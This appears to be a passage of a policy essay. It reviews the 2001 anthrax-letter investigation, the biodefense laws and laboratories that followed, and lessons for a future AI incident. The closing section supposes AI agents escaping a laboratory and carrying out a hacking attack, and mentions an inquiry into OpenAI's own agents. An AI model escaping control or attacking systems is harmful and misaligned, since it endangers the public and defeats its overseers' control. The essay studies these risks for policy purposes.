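The FBI had asked independent scientists to review its methods. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the laboratory work largely sound but several of the government's conclusions too strong.

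| Question | Department of Justice, 2010 | National Research Council, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the spores come from RMR-1029? | Conclusively, yes | The results fit, but don't prove it |
| Did Ivins submit a false sample from the flask? | The genetic evidence indicated that he did | That evidence was weaker than stated |
| How skilled was the mailer? | Significant technical skill | No significant conclusion possible |
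| Did anyone add a substance to help the spores float? | No | No evidence that anyone did |

The main doubt about tracing the powder to the flask, RMR-1029, is that the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, a possibility the FBI hadn't examined rigorously. The powder also didn't come directly from the flask. Someone would have had to take a sample, grow new spores from it and purify them, which could have taken a few days or several months.

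The panel didn't review the police evidence or judge whether Ivins was guilty. Its chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the science was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). Late in its work, the panel also learned that samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax had shown inconsistent signs of Ames DNA but no living bacteria. It asked for a fuller review of those data. The Justice Department had found no link between al-Qaeda and the letters.

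Ivins remains the best-supported suspect, because the late hours and the flask both implicate him. But a defense lawyer would have had plenty of grounds to contest the case. In July 2011, government lawyers defending a suit by the photo editor's widow wrote that the Army laboratory's containment area lacked the specialized equipment to make the dry powder, then had to ask the court to let them correct the statement. The government settled that suit too, for $2.5 million.

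### What Congress built in the meantime

Most of the new biodefense system was in place before the FBI blamed Ivins.

| Date | Measure | Where suspicion lay |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | The USA PATRIOT Act makes it a crime to possess dangerous biological agents without a peaceful purpose | Al-Qaeda, Iraq or an unknown American |
| January 2002 | A $2.9 billion bioterrorism appropriation | The FBI leaned toward a lone American |
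| June 2002 | The Bioterrorism Act makes laboratories register if they hold listed agents, and has the FBI check their staff | Many scientists, including Hatfill |
| July 2004 | Project BioShield sets aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines | Still Hatfill, among others |
| December 2006 | A new law creates the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies develop such products | No one charged |
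| January 2009 | An executive order on laboratory security | Ivins, whom the FBI had blamed five months earlier |

BioShield gave drug companies a guaranteed buyer for products that had almost no private market. Its first large contract, $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine, failed, and the government canceled it in 2006. Later purchases went better, and by 2014 the program had added 11 products to the national stockpile, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*.

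The same article puts the government's investment in civilian biodefense since 2001 at about $79 billion. That total can only be an estimate, because neither Congress nor the White House budget office officially tracks this spending as a whole (Watson and Watson, 2017). *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, the paper that reports this gap, estimates the spending at $12.9 billion for fiscal 2017 under a broad definition that includes nuclear threats and natural epidemics. About 13% of that, or $1.7 billion, was for programs against bioterrorism specifically.

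Research funded with about $1 billion a year in new money required new laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) describes the growth of biosafety level 3 laboratories, which handle germs such as anthrax that can cause lethal infections through the air, and level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola. The number of level 3 laboratories registered with the main federal program rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Five institutions had level 4 laboratories in 2004. Seven such laboratories were operating by June 2009, and GAO expected 13 once those under construction or planned had opened.

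### The response to an insider

If Ivins was guilty, the country needed better checks on people already allowed to handle anthrax. President Bush's January 2009 order mainly set up a group of officials to study the problem. President Obama's July 2010 order led to rules in 2012 that required laboratories holding the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, to assess whether staff were suitable before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterward.

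These rules filled a real gap. The checks under the 2002 act mostly searched databases for criminal convictions, long involuntary stays in mental hospitals and links to terrorism. Ivins told investigators about burglaries he had committed decades earlier, and his emails described serious psychological trouble, but such a search would probably have found nothing. He kept working with anthrax for years after Congress passed the act.

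The number of people with permission to handle the listed agents grew from 8,335 in 2004 to 10,365 in 2008. If each of them poses the same small risk, the total risk rose by 24%. Better vetting would have had to cut the risk per person by about 20% to offset that growth. GAO found that no one had evaluated the programs meant to catch unreliable insiders, so nobody knew whether vetting had achieved this.

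### September 11 and earlier plans as rival causes

The dates suggest that fear of Iraq and al-Qaeda did not produce all these institutions. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on the day of ABC's first bentonite report, so the report can't have influenced the law. The rules on dangerous agents extended a 1996 law that Congress passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. The government started a national stockpile of medicines in 1999. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) says that the laboratory expansion began in the 1990s and accelerated after the anthrax attack. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes preparedness spending as "already rising" before the 2002 increase.

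The September 11 attacks are an even stronger rival cause. They came first, killed almost 3,000 people and made every kind of terrorism a federal priority. *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of work at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, credits both sets of attacks with the growth of its biodefense research. The two sets of attacks happened so close together that no budget figure can separate their effects.

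BioShield is the measure most likely to have depended on the letters, since anthrax was one of its main targets and Bush didn't propose it until January 2003. But he was then preparing for a war over Iraq's alleged weapons, so fear of Iraq could have led to something similar without the letters.

If the FBI had named Ivins in November 2001, Congress would probably still have bought vaccines and antibiotics, because they work no matter who mails the spores. But it might have asked whether more laboratories would make the country safer, and it would have had a strong reason to demand psychological screening before expanding the workforce. The wrong suspicions therefore probably did more harm by leading Congress to omit precautions than by leading it to create unnecessary institutions. Suspicion of foreigners can't fully explain the omission, though, because the FBI was already investigating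 American scientists when Congress passed the 2002 act.

### Why nobody cut the programs back

By 2008 the anthrax attack was no longer the main argument for the programs. Bird flu had spread through Asia in 2004 and 2005, and *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* records that state health departments eventually received $550 million to prepare for a pandemic. The law that led to BARDA covered deliberate, accidental and natural emergencies, and proving that an American had sent the letters did not weaken the case for a flu vaccine.

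The money had also spread widely. Every state had at least one public level 3 laboratory by March 2009, and 13 universities had received federal grants to build regional ones. The laboratories' staff and their members of Congress had reasons to defend them.

No one was responsible for deciding whether the country had too many high-containment laboratories. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies and found that none was responsible for tracking them all. Each agency judged its own needs, so an unwelcome finding about one Army scientist didn't force any official to review the whole system. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* describes oversight as still "fragmented and self-policing" in July 2014, after accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had potentially exposed workers to anthrax.

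There was also no trial, which would have subjected the Army's security to weeks of public scrutiny. Representative Rush Holt, whose New Jersey district included the mailbox the killer used, repeatedly proposed an independent commission on the attacks, but Congress never created one.

### Did the programs prove useful anyway?

Supporters of the programs have a good answer to the charge of waste. BARDA helped pay for the Ebola vaccine that US regulators approved in 2019 and for several of the COVID-19 vaccines. A smallpox vaccine bought for biodefense became the main vaccine against mpox in 2022. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* reports that BARDA awarded $959 million between 2010 and 2019 to develop antibiotics, which drug companies often neglect because they earn little from them.

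This is persuasive about BARDA, whose mission Congress deliberately made broad, but much less so about the stockpile. The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget for most of the previous decade, and hospitals ran short of masks in 2020. The vaccine's maker, Emergent BioSolutions, grew out of the Michigan company that was the military's only supplier in 2001. The FBI investigated that company because it stood to profit from the attacks, but eventually blamed Ivins alone. Emergent's gain was lawful, but it shows how long the government can keep buying a product once there is a supplier to defend the purchase.

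The laboratories are harder to judge because they helped states test for new diseases but also increased the number of people who could cause an accident.

### What would carry over to an AI incident

An AI investigation could also have to rely on experts who are suspects, because few people know a dangerous technology well and one of them may be responsible for the damage. In October 2001 the Army laboratory where Ivins worked examined the powder from the Daschle letter, and Ivins later supplied samples for the FBI's comparison. OpenAI likewise supplied the records for the inquiry into its own agents.

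The flask, like a model account, didn't identify a person, because several people had used it. The extra growth step also has a parallel, since somebody can train a published model further and release a version that behaves differently from the original.

The most important similarity to the anthrax case is that the response can multiply the danger. Suppose officials blamed China for an attack by an American laboratory's escaped agent, and Congress then paid 30 more laboratories to build and test hacking agents for national defense. If each test had even a small chance of another escape, the country would have made the actual cause of the attack more likely to recur. An early requirement to isolate the tests and report escapes would add little burden and would reduce that risk if officials had blamed the wrong culprit.

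Other features of the anthrax case wouldn't carry over to an AI incident. Investigators could list nearly every laboratory that had the Ames strain, but anyone can download a DeepSeek model. On the other hand, anthrax leaves no log, and the FBI needed years to develop its genetic tests, whereas OpenAI recognized its own agents within days. The Army laboratory also belonged to the government that was investigating it, while most AI developers are private companies.

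The defense based on natural outbreaks would apply only to some purchases. Tested backups also help a hospital after an ordinary equipment failure. Military hacking teams have no such everyday use, so this defense would be weaker for them if the first attribution turned out to be wrong.
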